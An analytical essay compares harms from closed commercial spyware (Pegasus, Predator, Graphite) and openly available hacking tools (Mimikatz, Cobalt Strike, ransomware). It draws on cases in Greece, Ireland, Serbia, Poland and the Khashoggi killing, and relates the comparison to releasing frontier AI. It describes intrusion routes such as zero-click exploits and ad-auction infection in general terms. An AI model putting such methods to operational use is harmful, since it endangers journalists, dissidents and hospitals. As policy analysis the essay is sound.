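# Targeted repression and mass crime: the harms of closed and open hacking tools, and what they imply for frontier AI

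## What are closed and open hacking tools, and how can their harms be compared?

A hacking tool is software, or sometimes a technique, for getting into a computer, phone or network without its owner's permission. Security staff use these tools to find weaknesses in their own systems, while police, spies and criminals use them on other people's. Some tools are closed, either kept within the intelligence agency that built them or sold only to governments, and many others are open for anyone to download. Closed tools have become notorious for their use in spying on journalists and opposition politicians, and open tools for their part in ransomware and other mass crime. It is still unresolved in security policy how much a tool's harm depends on how it spreads, and AI companies and governments now face a version of this question when they decide who gets the most capable models.

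In 2021 someone installed Predator spyware on the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist who had been investigating alleged financial misconduct connected with Piraeus Bank. It stayed there for at least ten weeks, according to the International Press Institute's *Greece* (2026). Its operator could read his contacts, documents and messages and switch on his camera and microphone, according to Rijtano's *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (2026). In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people tied to Intellexa, the company that sold Predator, and suspended their sentences pending appeal. Nobody has established who ordered the spying. The Greek government denies ever buying or using Predator, and the country's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services in 2024, as Amnesty International notes in *Greece* (2026).

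In the second case, antivirus software at an Irish specialty hospital flagged an intruder's program on two machines on 10 May 2021. When staff asked their security contractor about it, they were told the risk was low. Four days later, criminals set off ransomware called Conti in that hospital, in five others and across the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health care. The HSE switched off all its computer systems, and 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Hospitals lost the treatment plans of some cancer patients who were halfway through radiotherapy. The HSE refused to pay the ransom. The attackers released a working decryption key after six days anyway, but recovery took more than four months. This account comes from PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE commissioned.

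### The tools

An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner did not allow. If the software's maker has not yet issued a fix, the flaw is a zero-day, and an exploit for it can work even on a fully updated device. In early 2025, for example, a customer of the Israeli company Paragon got into a European journalist's iPhone through Apple's iMessage. This was a zero-click infection, meaning the journalist did not have to tap on anything. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found traces of the infection and described them in *Graphite Caught*. Citizen Lab believes the journalist could not have seen the infection happen. Apple has since fixed the flaw.

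Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for secretly reading and controlling a target's device. Examples include Paragon's Graphite, Predator, and Pegasus, which is made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. Security professionals use penetration-testing tools to attack an organisation, with its consent, to show it where it is weak.

Ransomware is extortion in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. The word also refers to the program that locks the data, but attackers usually run that program at the end of a longer intrusion and use other tools for the earlier steps. In Ireland the intrusion started in March, when an HSE employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. On 31 March antivirus software on the employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing tool, and Mimikatz, a public program that extracts passwords from Windows.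 The HSE had set the antivirus software only to monitor, not to block, so the attackers carried on.

### Who can get them

Hacking tools range from closed to open. The most closed are those that a state builds and keeps to itself, as the US National Security Agency allegedly did at first with the exploit EternalBlue.

At the next step, companies sell only to governments, as NSO Group says it does. *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, counts over 80 countries as users. Still, the vendor knows its customers. Because each customer normally runs separate servers, Citizen Lab could link two infected or targeted journalists to the same unnamed buyer.

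Tools that a company licenses to vetted firms, such as Cobalt Strike, are more open. Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, vets buyers and binds them to usage restrictions and export controls, as Microsoft explains in *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). The most open tools, such as Mimikatz, are free to everyone.

Hacking tools range from closed, meaning held by a state or sold by a vendor only to selected buyers, to open, meaning anyone can download and use them. Tools along this range differ in how many people can use them, how much the supplier knows about those users, and whether the supplier can still refuse them access. Once a tool is free to download, nobody can recall the copies people already have.

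Closed tools can become open. Cobalt Strike is closed by its licence, but criminals share cracked copies, so for them it is effectively open. *Harmonizing Recent Campaigns to Tame the Hacking Marketplace* (Landi, 2024) recounts how EternalBlue leaked and how North Korea and Russia then used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. Less often, a leaked tool is brought partly back under control. A three-year police operation against unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593 of them, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike*. Fortra later said malicious use had fallen by 80%, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra is the tool's vendor and may overstate its success, but the figure still suggests that a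 company backed by courts and police can regain some control over a leaked tool.

Ransomware is hard to place on this scale. Criminal groups often rent it to partners, whom they vet in their own way. The group behind Medusa, a ransomware operation active since 2021, gives its partners different levels of trust according to their experience and profitability. Under a strict reading of the definition, Medusa's program is a closed tool because it is sold to selected buyers. The publicly available software that such groups use to break into systems matters more to the debate about open tools.

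### Describing a harm

A tool's harm profile is the pattern of harm it tends to cause. It has six features, and the two opening cases differ on nearly all of them.

| Feature | Meaning | Koukakis's phone | Irish health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | How many people the harm reaches | One man, and the people who wrote to him | Thousands of patients, plus staff |
| Severity | How badly each victim suffers | Ten weeks of near-total access to his phone | From a postponed appointment to interrupted cancer treatment |
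| Who inflicts it | The attacker and the attacker's motive | Unknown; the judge referred to "unknown third parties" | Criminals who wanted money |
| Who is selected | How the attacker picks victims | A particular reporter, probably for his work | Probably whoever opened the attachment |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the harm | No one can make a reader forget a source's name | Nearly all systems came back; the attackers still had the stolen data |
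| Effects beyond the victim | Harm to people and institutions the attacker never touched | Sources may stop trusting reporters | Late passports and child-benefit payments |

Mass crime can hurt some of its many victims badly, so comparing it with targeted repression is not simply a matter of weighing severe harm to a few people against slight harm to many. In February 2026, ransomware forced the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which runs the state's only top-level trauma hospital, to cancel appointments and elective surgery for nine days, as Dilworth (2026) reports in *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*. Many patients were given a new date, but Tara Wilson had a double mastectomy cancelled and could not reach the hospital to rebook it, according to Mississippi Today's *Patients face canceled surgeries and delayed care amid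 UMMC cyberattack*. Severity varies so much within a single attack that an average understates the harm to the worst-affected victims.

Spyware victims are also harder to count than ransomware victims, because ransomware comes with a note demanding money, while spyware is designed to go unnoticed. WhatsApp warned the Italian editor Francesco Cancellato in January 2025 that someone had targeted him with Graphite, but Citizen Lab could not at first confirm an infection, because Android phones keep patchy logs. Italian prosecutors confirmed the hack only in March 2026, as Citizen Lab records in *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). Any count of spyware victims is therefore a minimum. With ransomware, it is harder to measure how the disruption affected people. PwC found too little data to say how far patient care had suffered in Ireland, partly because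 of a backlog of paper records and partly because COVID-19 and a shortage of consultants were straining the same hospitals.

### Why price should matter

There is an economic reason to expect closed tools to hurt a few chosen people and open tools to hurt many. Let *v* be what an attacker expects to gain from one more target, and *c* what attacking that target takes in money, staff time and risk of exposure. The attack makes sense only when *v* is greater than *c*.

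For commercial spyware, *c* should be high. The customer pays the vendor, and someone has to read the data collected. Each use of a zero-day also risks discovery, after which the software's maker issues a fix and the exploit stops working on updated devices for every customer who relied on it. Suppose that targeting one more phone costs $20,000. A thief could recover that much from hardly any phone owner, but a minister may well be willing to pay it to spy on a reporter with a source inside the ministry.

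With an open tool, the software costs nothing, and *c* shrinks to the attacker's time and whatever the victim's defences add, so it makes sense to look for easy victims. Medusa's operators do roughly this. They go after organisations with unpatched software in any sector, and had hit over 500 victims by April 2026, according to CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025, updated 2026). The three US agencies found no indication that the group develops its own zero-days, but it does use Mimikatz and other publicly available programs. Attacks can still be expensive. Medusa offers brokers between $100 and $1 million for access to a network, and it sets its ransom demands by the victim's published revenue. Criminals therefore also select their targets, but from a much larger pool and for financial gain.

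The range of possible users has the same effect. Governments are few, and they have political opponents to spy on and police who can act on what the spyware finds. Anyone could use an open tool. Most users are probably honest, but a small dishonest fraction of a very large group is still a lot of people, and money is the motive they are most likely to share.

This hypothesis depends on *c* being high, which keeping a tool closed does not guarantee. Russia's SORM system, which Recorded Future describes, builds surveillance into internet providers and so allows mass monitoring without breaking into anyone's phone. Access to it is closed, but watching one more person presumably costs very little, so the state has no need to be selective. If the hypothesis is right about commercial spyware, it is right because of the price, and a fall in the price would change the prediction even if the customers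 stayed the same. The hypothesis would also be less plausible if states widely used open tools against hand-picked dissidents, or if a large share of mass crime relied on tools leaked from governments. EternalBlue shows that leaked government tools can be used for mass crime, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

### Total harm and attributable share

Even if the hypothesis holds and open tools do turn up mostly in mass crime, publishing them may not have caused that crime. A tool's total harm is all the harm in which it plays a part. The harm attributable to its being open or closed is *H*₁ − *H*₂, where *H*₁ is the actual harm and *H*₂ is the harm there would be if only the tool's distribution were different. For example, if criminals use an open tool in 100 attacks and would have carried out 70 of them with something else had it been closed, the total harm is 100 attacks,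 of which 30 are attributable to the tool's being open.

The difference can be negative. Landi points out that legitimate researchers use many of the same tools to find security holes. Closing a tool also takes it away from them, so *H*₂ has to include the attacks they would then fail to prevent.

The Irish case shows how hard the subtraction is. PwC concluded that the attackers relied on "relatively well-known techniques and software", which suggests that they could have found substitutes, though perhaps slower or clumsier ones. Defence also made an obvious difference. The same attackers got into Ireland's Department of Health, but a contractor raised the alarm the day before the ransomware ran, and the department blocked it on the vast majority of its systems. The tools may still have mattered, since an attack can need both a good tool and a careless defender, but nobody can attribute all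 the harm from the HSE's four months of disruption to the availability of Mimikatz.

The harm of a closed tool should also be measured against what would have happened without it. Greek intelligence had already wiretapped Koukakis by conventional means in the summer of 2020, which the government admits and calls lawful, so some surveillance of him needed no spyware. Predator added access to his encrypted messages and files, and a live microphone. What would have happened had Predator been *open* is a separate question. If anyone could have downloaded it, far more people could have used it for a while, but phone makers could also have studied it and fixed the flaws it relied on. Secrecy keeps such flaws unpatched, and as Recorded Future stresses, an unpatched flaw endangers everyone who uses the technology.

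### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. In a gated release, the developer gives the model only to selected organisations. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is a hacking tool, and its developer must decide how widely to share it, on the same scale that runs from EternalBlue to Mimikatz. People who want such models closed worry about mass misuse, while those who want them open worry about what a few powerful holders would do with them. Closed and open hacking tools have both existed for years, long enough to leave victims, court cases and incident reviews to compare.

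## How do closed tools come to be used against journalists and opponents?

Spyware used to hack journalists was often bought for a purpose few people would object to, such as reading the phones of terrorists or drug traffickers. After a police force or intelligence agency buys a system, someone approves a target, an operator infects that person's phone and copies its contents, and officials decide what to do with the material. The software works the same way on a reporter's phone as on a trafficker's. Who makes these decisions, and whether anyone checks them, determines whether the result is policing or targeted repression, meaning state action against people because of their journalism, politics or activism.

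### Buying the system

A government does not need skilled hackers of its own to use commercial spyware, because vendors provide training, upgrades and technical support with the purchase (Feldstein and Kot, 2023, *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). It does need the money to buy it. NSO Group charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to a tool that infected phones through WhatsApp, according to *Court document reveals locations of thousands of WhatsApp victims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025), which draws on WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company.

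According to Feldstein and Kot's inventory of buyers, at least 74 governments bought spyware or phone-extraction tools from commercial firms between 2011 and 2023, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies. That is not the number of governments with spyware like Pegasus, because it includes buyers of phone-extraction tools, which copy the contents of a device that police already hold. Over 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought such tools. The inventory also depends on what leaks out. The Italian vendor Hacking Team appears in it often, partly because a 2015 breach exposed 400 gigabytes of its data, including customer invoices. Vendors that protected their data better are probably underrepresented. A December 2020 edition listed 65 governments, but the researchers have since changed the inventory's scope, so the rise to 74 is a poor measure of growth.

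More recent figures measure slightly different things. Recorded Future's count of over 80 countries is higher but does not come from the same list. SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital-rights group, applied Carnegie's approach to West Asia and North Africa only, and found that NSO, Intellexa, Candiru and the phone-extraction firm Cellebrite were the most active vendors there. In August 2026 Apple warned people in 110 countries that mercenary spyware had probably targeted them (Vicens, 2026, *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware*). That figure counts the countries where the targets were, and one government can spy on people in many countries.

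Abuse first becomes easy when the purchase is secret. Spyware companies build complicated corporate structures that hide where they are registered and who their clients are, and governments seldom disclose that they are clients. If parliament and judges do not know a system exists, parliament cannot ask to see its logs and judges will not ask whether police used it. In the Koukakis case in Greece, nobody has admitted to being the customer. Police have a good reason to hide which phones they are watching, but it is much less clear why they should need to hide that they own the system.

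Scandals have done little to reduce demand. After the German vendor FinFisher closed and Hacking Team lost most of its business, governments moved to NSO, Candiru and Cytrox. Some governments evidently buy from several vendors. Citizen Lab found that Egyptian operators had NSO's Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator on the phone of the opposition politician Ayman Nour at the same time.

### Choosing a target

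International law permits some intrusive surveillance. According to Feldstein and Kot's summary, the target should be a specific person whom the state suspects of a serious crime or of threatening national security. Investigators should first exhaust less intrusive methods or show that they would be futile, and they should collect only relevant data, and only for a limited time. Feldstein and Kot think governments rarely meet these standards. David Kaye, a former United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote that a system for controlling such surveillance "hardly exists".

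Closed tools come to be used against journalists and opponents in large part because "security" is loosely defined. A judge can test a claim that someone is suspected of murder because murder has a definition, but a threat to national security has a far looser one, and the government applying it may be the one the target has been criticising. In Serbia, for example, protests began in November 2024 after a station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people. Aleksandar Vučić, who was president until shortly before the October 2026 election, has repeatedly claimed without evidence that foreigners organised the student protests to "destroy" the country, and the authorities have detained scores of students for alleged anti-state activities, according to the Associated Press' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026). An official who accepts Vučić's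 claim can sincerely treat any student organiser as a security threat.

The people targeted in Serbia fit that pattern. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) finds with high confidence that someone hacked the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, with Pegasus during 2026. Đokić had supported the students and refused to help with a crackdown on them. Rade Bajić, a prosecutor, received a warning from Apple in August. Smalley's *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (2026) reports that he had investigated alleged corruption in a property project linked to Jared Kushner, the US president's son-in-law, and had to give up the case in November 2025 without explanation. EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026), drawing on work by the Serbian digital-rights group SHARE Foundation, reports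 at least 14 other targets, including a member of parliament, a local councillor, activists and students.

The evidence is stronger for some of these people than for others. When SHARE published its findings in September, researchers had confirmed Pegasus on one student's phone and an Android program called NoviSpy in at least two other cases. They were still examining eleven phones whose owners had received Apple's warnings, according to *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* (Smalley, 2026). Security researchers regard those warnings as reliable signs of targeting, but they do not show that an infection succeeded.

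No one has published direct proof of who the operator was. Serbian authorities have denied being behind earlier attacks, and the speaker of parliament, Ana Brnabić, rejected the September findings, as ENIKOS's *Σερβία* (2026) notes. The circumstantial case against the state is still strong. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, the known targets were mostly people at odds with the Serbian government, and the attacks clustered around the local elections of March 2026. A foreign government would probably have less interest in a Serbian local councillor than the Serbian government would.

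Price protects journalists and opponents less than one might expect. NSO earned at least $31 million from its WhatsApp tool in 2019, and WhatsApp counted about 1,400 targets. That is roughly $22,000 per target, or less if customers also reached phones that WhatsApp did not catch. But this average is the wrong figure for predicting whom a government will add next. Suppose a ministry has paid $6.8 million for a year's licence. The licence works out at $136,000 per person if the ministry watches 50 people, and $13,600 if it watches 500. Adding a fifty-first target takes only an operator's time and slightly raises the risk that someone discovers the exploit. Because the ministry has already spent most of the money, *c* in the inequality between *v* and *c* is small for one more reporter, and *v* need not be large.

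The high price that deters criminals therefore does little to limit whom a government targets once it has paid. A licence that caps the number of phones under surveillance at once would make the government somewhat more selective, because watching a journalist would then mean dropping a suspect. Staff time is another limit, since someone has to read the intercepted material. Zero-click infection makes targeting easier because operators no longer have to devise a message that a particular person would tap on, and Feldstein and Kot regard it as a powerful temptation for political leaders to target more people.

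### Getting into the phone

An operator can reach a phone through a malicious link or a flaw in a messaging app. In October 2026 Citizen Lab described another route, which it calls AdFection, that uses online advertising. The victims it documented were at Al Jazeera, the Qatar-based broadcaster.

When someone opens a website or an app, companies such as Google often hold a split-second auction for the advertising space, and the bidders receive information about the device. Discover-Tech, an Israeli company, bid in these auctions while presenting itself as an ordinary advertising firm. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* describes it as a bridge between spyware companies and the advertising business. *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* (Kaňuchová, 2026) reports that Discover-Tech's customers could select one person by advertising identifier, browser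 cookie or internet address. Discover-Tech then bought an ad that would appear on that person's screen.

The ad contained a script that contacted Discover-Tech's server as soon as it was displayed. The server sent nothing back to most viewers, but it could send a chosen target code that ran without a click. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) reports that logs from infected Al Jazeera devices show contact with Discover-Tech after an ad appeared, then a connection to a server of the Israeli spyware vendor Candiru, which checked the device before infection. The exchanges that carried the ads never handled the malicious code, so they had little chance of catching it. Vetting was also weak, relying mainly on what companies said about themselves. Under this system, Google and the advertising industry's trade body had listed Discover-Tech as certified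 or approved since 2020, until both removed it in October 2026.

News reports disagree about how many infections there were. Citizen Lab states with high confidence that attackers targeted and infected devices at Al Jazeera. Kaňuchová reports that at least 45 devices were *targeted* in 2024 and 2025, and the headline of the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) also refers to targeting. But Smalley's *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (2026) reports that the ads *infected* devices used by at least 45 journalists, and Heer's *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (2026) quotes CBC News as also reporting at least 45 infections. EconoTimes states that 45 is not a count of confirmed infections. It is not a strong source by itself, but the cautious reading is better here,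 which is that at least 45 devices were targeted and an unknown number of them were infected.

Finding those few dozen devices involved many others. Between March and June 2026, after the known attacks on Al Jazeera, Discover-Tech bid on about 3.77 billion ad placements and won roughly 442 million. Smalley reports that its ads directed millions of devices to contact Candiru's servers, probably for tracking and reconnaissance. Almost none of these devices were infected, but their owners still had data collected about them. The harm from closed tools therefore includes this wider, milder intrusion, which a count of hacked phones leaves out.

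### Using the material

Spyware gives its operator near-total access to a phone, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that investigators should take only relevant data. A warrant might cover conversations with one suspected smuggler, but the operator can also read messages from the phone owner's doctor, lawyer and children.

Abuse can occur after surveillance has been properly approved as well as before. Police may use the collected material as evidence in court, where a judge and a defence lawyer see it, but intelligence agencies may keep it to themselves. Officials can also leak it. In Serbia, Smalley reports, a television network friendly to the ruling party read out live the text messages of a victim whose phone had been infected with NoviSpy, not Pegasus. If the messages came from the spyware, its operator evidently had a way of passing them to a pro-government station, which is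 a clue to the operator's identity. The most notorious use of such material followed the infection of phones belonging to people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the exiled Saudi journalist whom assassins killed in the Saudi consulate in Türkiye. Feldstein and Kot think Saudi operatives probably used what they learned to help plan the murder.

### How many people, and who they were

WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO produced an unusually good count of one hacking campaign. A court exhibit lists the locations of 1,223 people in 51 countries whom NSO's customers targeted through the app in April and May 2019. Mexico had 456 of them, over a third, followed by India with 100, Bahrain with 82 and Morocco with 69. Spain had 12 and the United States had one. Franceschi-Bicchierai cautions that a target's location does not identify the customer. For example, the list includes Syria, where NSO cannot export,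 so a customer outside Syria was presumably spying on someone inside it.

WhatsApp put the total at about 1,400 and identified more than 100 as human rights activists, journalists or other members of civil society. That share, about 7%, is a minimum, because identifying such people requires connecting a phone number with a name and then recognising what the person does. This is harder for a village organiser, or for an activist's sister whose phone was a way of reaching the activist, than for a newspaper editor. In *The Great iPwn*, a 2020 report on a different Pegasus exploit that worked through Apple's iMessage, Citizen Lab suspected that the infections it had observed were a minuscule fraction of the total.

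We don't know how many of the other 1,300 people were legitimate targets. Some may have been traffickers under investigation with a judge's approval, while others could have been opposition politicians, foreign diplomats or somebody's business rivals, who would not necessarily count as civil society. Let *a* be the fraction of these 1,300 whom governments had no lawful reason to hack, and assume that hacking the 100 identified people was always abusive. The abusive share of the campaign is then (100 + 1,300*a*)/1,400, which is about 12% if *a* is 5% and about 54% if *a* is 50%. The exhibit contains locations but no case files, so it gives no basis for choosing between these values.

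A larger figure, though harder to interpret, comes from a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, a consortium of 16 media outlets, investigated the list, which it believed contained numbers NSO's clients had selected for targeting. Its reporters matched over 1,000 of the numbers to people in more than 50 countries. According to Feldstein and Kot, these people included 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists, at least 65 business executives and more than 600 politicians and officials. Three presidents, ten prime ministers and a king were on the list.

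The list is evidence that the clients' interest extended well beyond criminals, to hundreds of politicians and journalists. It does not prove that anyone infected 50,000 phones, because a customer may enter a number and never attack it, or attack it and fail. NSO denied that the numbers were its customers' targets. Amnesty International's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found traces of infection or attempted infection on 37, which is strong evidence that the list was connected to Pegasus. But those phones belonged to people whom reporters could find and who agreed to hand them over, so the same rate should not be assumed for the other numbers. The people identified are not a reliable guide to the whole list either, since they make up only about 2% of it and reporters can recognise a minister much more easily than a suspected arms dealer.

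### The case for lawful use

NSO says that government agencies use its products to combat serious crime and terrorism. There is a reasonable argument for allowing this. Suspects now talk through encrypted apps, so a conventional wiretap may record nothing that police can read, and the messages are legible only on the phones themselves. Hacking one suspect's phone also leaves everyone else's encryption intact, while a law requiring weaker encryption would not. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Pegasus had helped the Mexican authorities capture the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, and that European investigators had used it to stop terrorist plots. But Mexico also had the largest group of the 1,223 WhatsApp targets, so a government's success against a trafficker does not guarantee that it will choose its other targets appropriately.

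Publicly known cases probably make the proportion of abuse look higher than it is. Citizen Lab and Amnesty examine phones that journalists and activists bring to them, whereas a trafficker who suspects police spyware is unlikely to seek their help. Police are also reluctant to reveal how they got into a phone. But abusive uses are undercounted too, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are undercounted more than lawful ones.

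Critics disagree about whether better rules would be enough. Feldstein and Kot accept that a specific serious crime or a grave threat can justify intrusive surveillance, but say few governments have the necessary safeguards. Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights, went further, calling it "virtually unimaginable" that the use of Pegasus could ever comply with European human rights law. The disagreement depends largely on whether an operator with total access to a phone can be made to look at only part of it. Mijatović's objection would be much weaker if software could enforce that limit and an independent inspector could read the logs. A warrant seems to add little if the limit depends on the operator's restraint.

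The vendor can know more than the public does about how customers use its spyware. NSO disconnected ten government customers after reports that they had abused its spyware, which suggests that the company took at least some complaints seriously. But those governments had the tool until somebody complained, and any customer whose victims never found out would have kept its access.

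## What does targeted surveillance do to its victims and to public life?

A government that NSO cuts off keeps whatever it has already copied from people's phones. Some of those people never learn they were watched. Others find out when their messages appear in public, as happened to Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the campaign of Poland's main opposition party in the 2019 parliamentary election.

### The hacking of Krzysztof Brejza

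Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) bought Pegasus in 2017, under the national-conservative Law and Justice (PiS) government, with money from the Ministry of Justice. Computer Weekly reports that a Polish Senate committee later found that the ministry had acted unlawfully and had disguised the purchase as general crime-fighting technology.

The CBA requested the surveillance of Brejza, according to Rijtano. Citizen Lab found that his phone was infected repeatedly between April and October 2019, the month of the election. His wife, Dorota Brejza, testified that the first infections came through phishing messages that seemed to be from people he knew, and that by July the spyware could infect the phone without any action from him, as Polskie Radio reports. The news site Notes from Poland reports 33 hacks. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told a US congressional committee that the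 hacks often coincided with important events and meetings before the election, according to The Record's *Polish Senate investigation recommends potential criminal charges for politicians*. That timing would be odd for a corruption inquiry, although with more than one hack a week, some would have fallen near an important meeting by chance.

In August 2019 TVP Info, a state-run television channel, published private messages from Brejza's phone. The Senate committee found that someone had first altered them, swapping senders and recipients and combining 19 old text messages into a single email. According to an Associated Press report in The Independent, the doctored texts made it look as if Brejza had created an online group to spread hateful anti-government propaganda, but no such group existed. The committee counted 500 items defaming him and his family during the campaign. Brejza says the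 operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years, and turned to forgery because they had found nothing against him.

The infection is well established. Citizen Lab found it, and Amnesty's technicians independently confirmed it, according to Amnesty International's *Use of Pegasus spyware to hack politicians highlights threat to civil society* (2022). In December 2023 a Polish court also accepted that Pegasus had been on the phone. It ordered the state broadcaster TVP to apologise and pay Brejza 200,000 zloty (about €46,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish state TV ordered to apologise over publishing messages of politician* (2023). The figure of 85,000 messages comes from the Brejzas themselves.

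Notes from Poland reports that when the story broke, the prime minister of the time suggested that foreign agencies might have done the hacking, and one victim replied that Polish state media had published his texts. PiS now argues that the authorities used Pegasus only with court approval and only against legitimate suspects. Even if that is true, the defence is incomplete, because a judge who let investigators read a suspect's phone presumably did not approve giving rewritten messages to a television channel.

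Pegasus probably supplied the old messages used to make the forged email. Police could have intercepted Brejza's new text messages through his phone company without spyware, but a wiretap records only what people send while it is running. A hostile broadcaster could also have invented the whole correspondence, but real phrases and names make a forgery harder to deny. The smear also needed a television channel willing to broadcast it.

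### Exposed sources and contacts

Donald Tusk, Poland's current prime minister, says the PiS government's surveillance covered his lawyer, his wife and his daughter. The operator could see what they had written to a target without targeting them.

For journalists, the main harm is usually the exposure of their contacts, some of whom could lose a job or go to prison for talking. Someone used Pegasus spyware at least 226 times against staff of El Faro, an independent news outlet in El Salvador, between June 2020 and November 2021. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the journalists in court, says the attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). If so, the operator probably wanted to learn what El Faro was about to publish and who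 its sources were.

Hacking a reporter's phone can also deter sources whom the operator never identifies. Talking to a reporter makes sense only if the benefit to the source exceeds the loss from exposure multiplied by the probability, as the source sees it, that someone is reading the reporter's phone. Suppose exposure would cost a civil servant $50,000 in lost pay. If news of a hack raises the civil servant's estimate of that probability from 1% to 20%, the expected cost of a conversation rises from $500 to $10,000. Because the risk depends on the reporter's phone, one hack can discourage everyone who was thinking of calling that phone, including people not important enough to be hacked themselves.

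The vendor may be able to see the material as well. *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026) describes an expert report from Poland's domestic intelligence agency, which concluded that NSO controlled the server that infected phones and had the technical means to reach the data Pegasus collected. Prosecutors also found that the data had left the country, according to *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (Notes from Poland, 2026). Tusk says that NSO had access to intercepted communications and that it cooperates with Israeli intelligence. He has published no evidence for this, and his justice minister, who confirmed that NSO could have reached the data, did not say whether it ever had. But even the possibility means that a source has to worry about a foreign company as well as the police.

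### Arrest and violence

Good forensic evidence indicates that spyware infected the phones of people around Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed at the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. Citizen Lab, in *The Kingdom Came to Canada* (2018), concluded with high confidence that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Montreal. The infection dated from June, over three months before the killing. Abdulaziz had been messaging Khashoggi about organising an online campaign against the Saudi government.

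The evidence about the two women closest to Khashoggi is less relevant to how he died. Amnesty's technicians found that someone infected the phone of his fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, four days after the killing, too late to have helped the killers. Someone also tried to install Pegasus on the phone of Hanan Elatr, whom Khashoggi married in 2018, while she was in custody at Dubai airport in April of that year. A Citizen Lab researcher who examined her phone for the Washington Post could not tell whether the attempt had worked. Nobody has published a forensic examination of Khashoggi's own phones.

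To conclude that Pegasus contributed to the murder, one has to infer that the operator read Abdulaziz's conversations with Khashoggi, that the contents reached the people planning the operation, and that those people acted differently as a result. The first is likely, because the spyware is designed to read messages. There is no public proof of the other two. In 2021 US intelligence officials published their assessment that the Saudi crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. They based it on his control over decisions in the kingdom and on the involvement of his adviser and bodyguards, and did not mention spyware. The killers also did not need spyware to know when Khashoggi would arrive, because he had gone to the consulate on 28 September for papers he needed to marry, and staff had told him to return.

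Spyware could more plausibly have added to the motive, by revealing that Khashoggi, a well-known columnist, was helping younger dissidents to organise. NSO's chief executive at the time said the company had checked and that none of its products had targeted Khashoggi. Even if true, that would not explain the infection of Abdulaziz's phone. Feldstein and Kot's view that Saudi operatives probably used the material in planning the murder is reasonable, but it is an inference.

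It is also hard to tell whether spyware led to an arrest. In June 2020 Amnesty reported that someone had attacked the phone of Omar Radi, a Moroccan investigative journalist, with NSO's tools. Police arrested him the following month, and a court later sentenced him to six years for espionage and rape, charges he denied. The timing looks suspicious, but the authorities had already prosecuted Radi over a tweet criticising a judge, and they did not need spyware for that case.

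Single cases cannot show whether surveillance makes repression more common, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same dissident without it. The political scientist Xu Xu tried a broader comparison in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Xu argues that dictators who cannot tell secret opponents from loyal citizens have a reason to keep everybody content with public services. If surveillance lets them identify their opponents, they can arrest those people instead and spend less on everyone else.

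Chinese counties acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. Xu used a method called difference-in-differences to compare changes in counties that had the systems with changes over the same period in counties that did not. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose with surveillance, while the provision of public goods fell. The method assumes that the two groups of counties would have changed in similar ways without surveillance. If officials installed surveillance first where they expected trouble, some of the extra arrests would have happened anyway.

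Only part of this finding carries over to spyware. China monitors whole populations, partly to discover opponents the police don't yet know about, whereas a spyware operator usually starts with a known target. Spyware can also identify new people, since a hacked phone contains an address book, and better information probably leads to more arrests in both cases. But reading a few hundred phones seems very unlikely to make a government confident enough to cut spending on schools.

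Anita Gohdes's *Repression Technology* (2020) studies killings by the Syrian government during the civil war. Gohdes used software to classify written records of deaths as targeted or indiscriminate, and compared them with the level of internet access in different parts of the country. A larger share of the violence was targeted where people had more access, and the government killed more indiscriminately where it restricted access. Gohdes argues that people who are online give the state information about whom to look for, which the state loses when it cuts them off.

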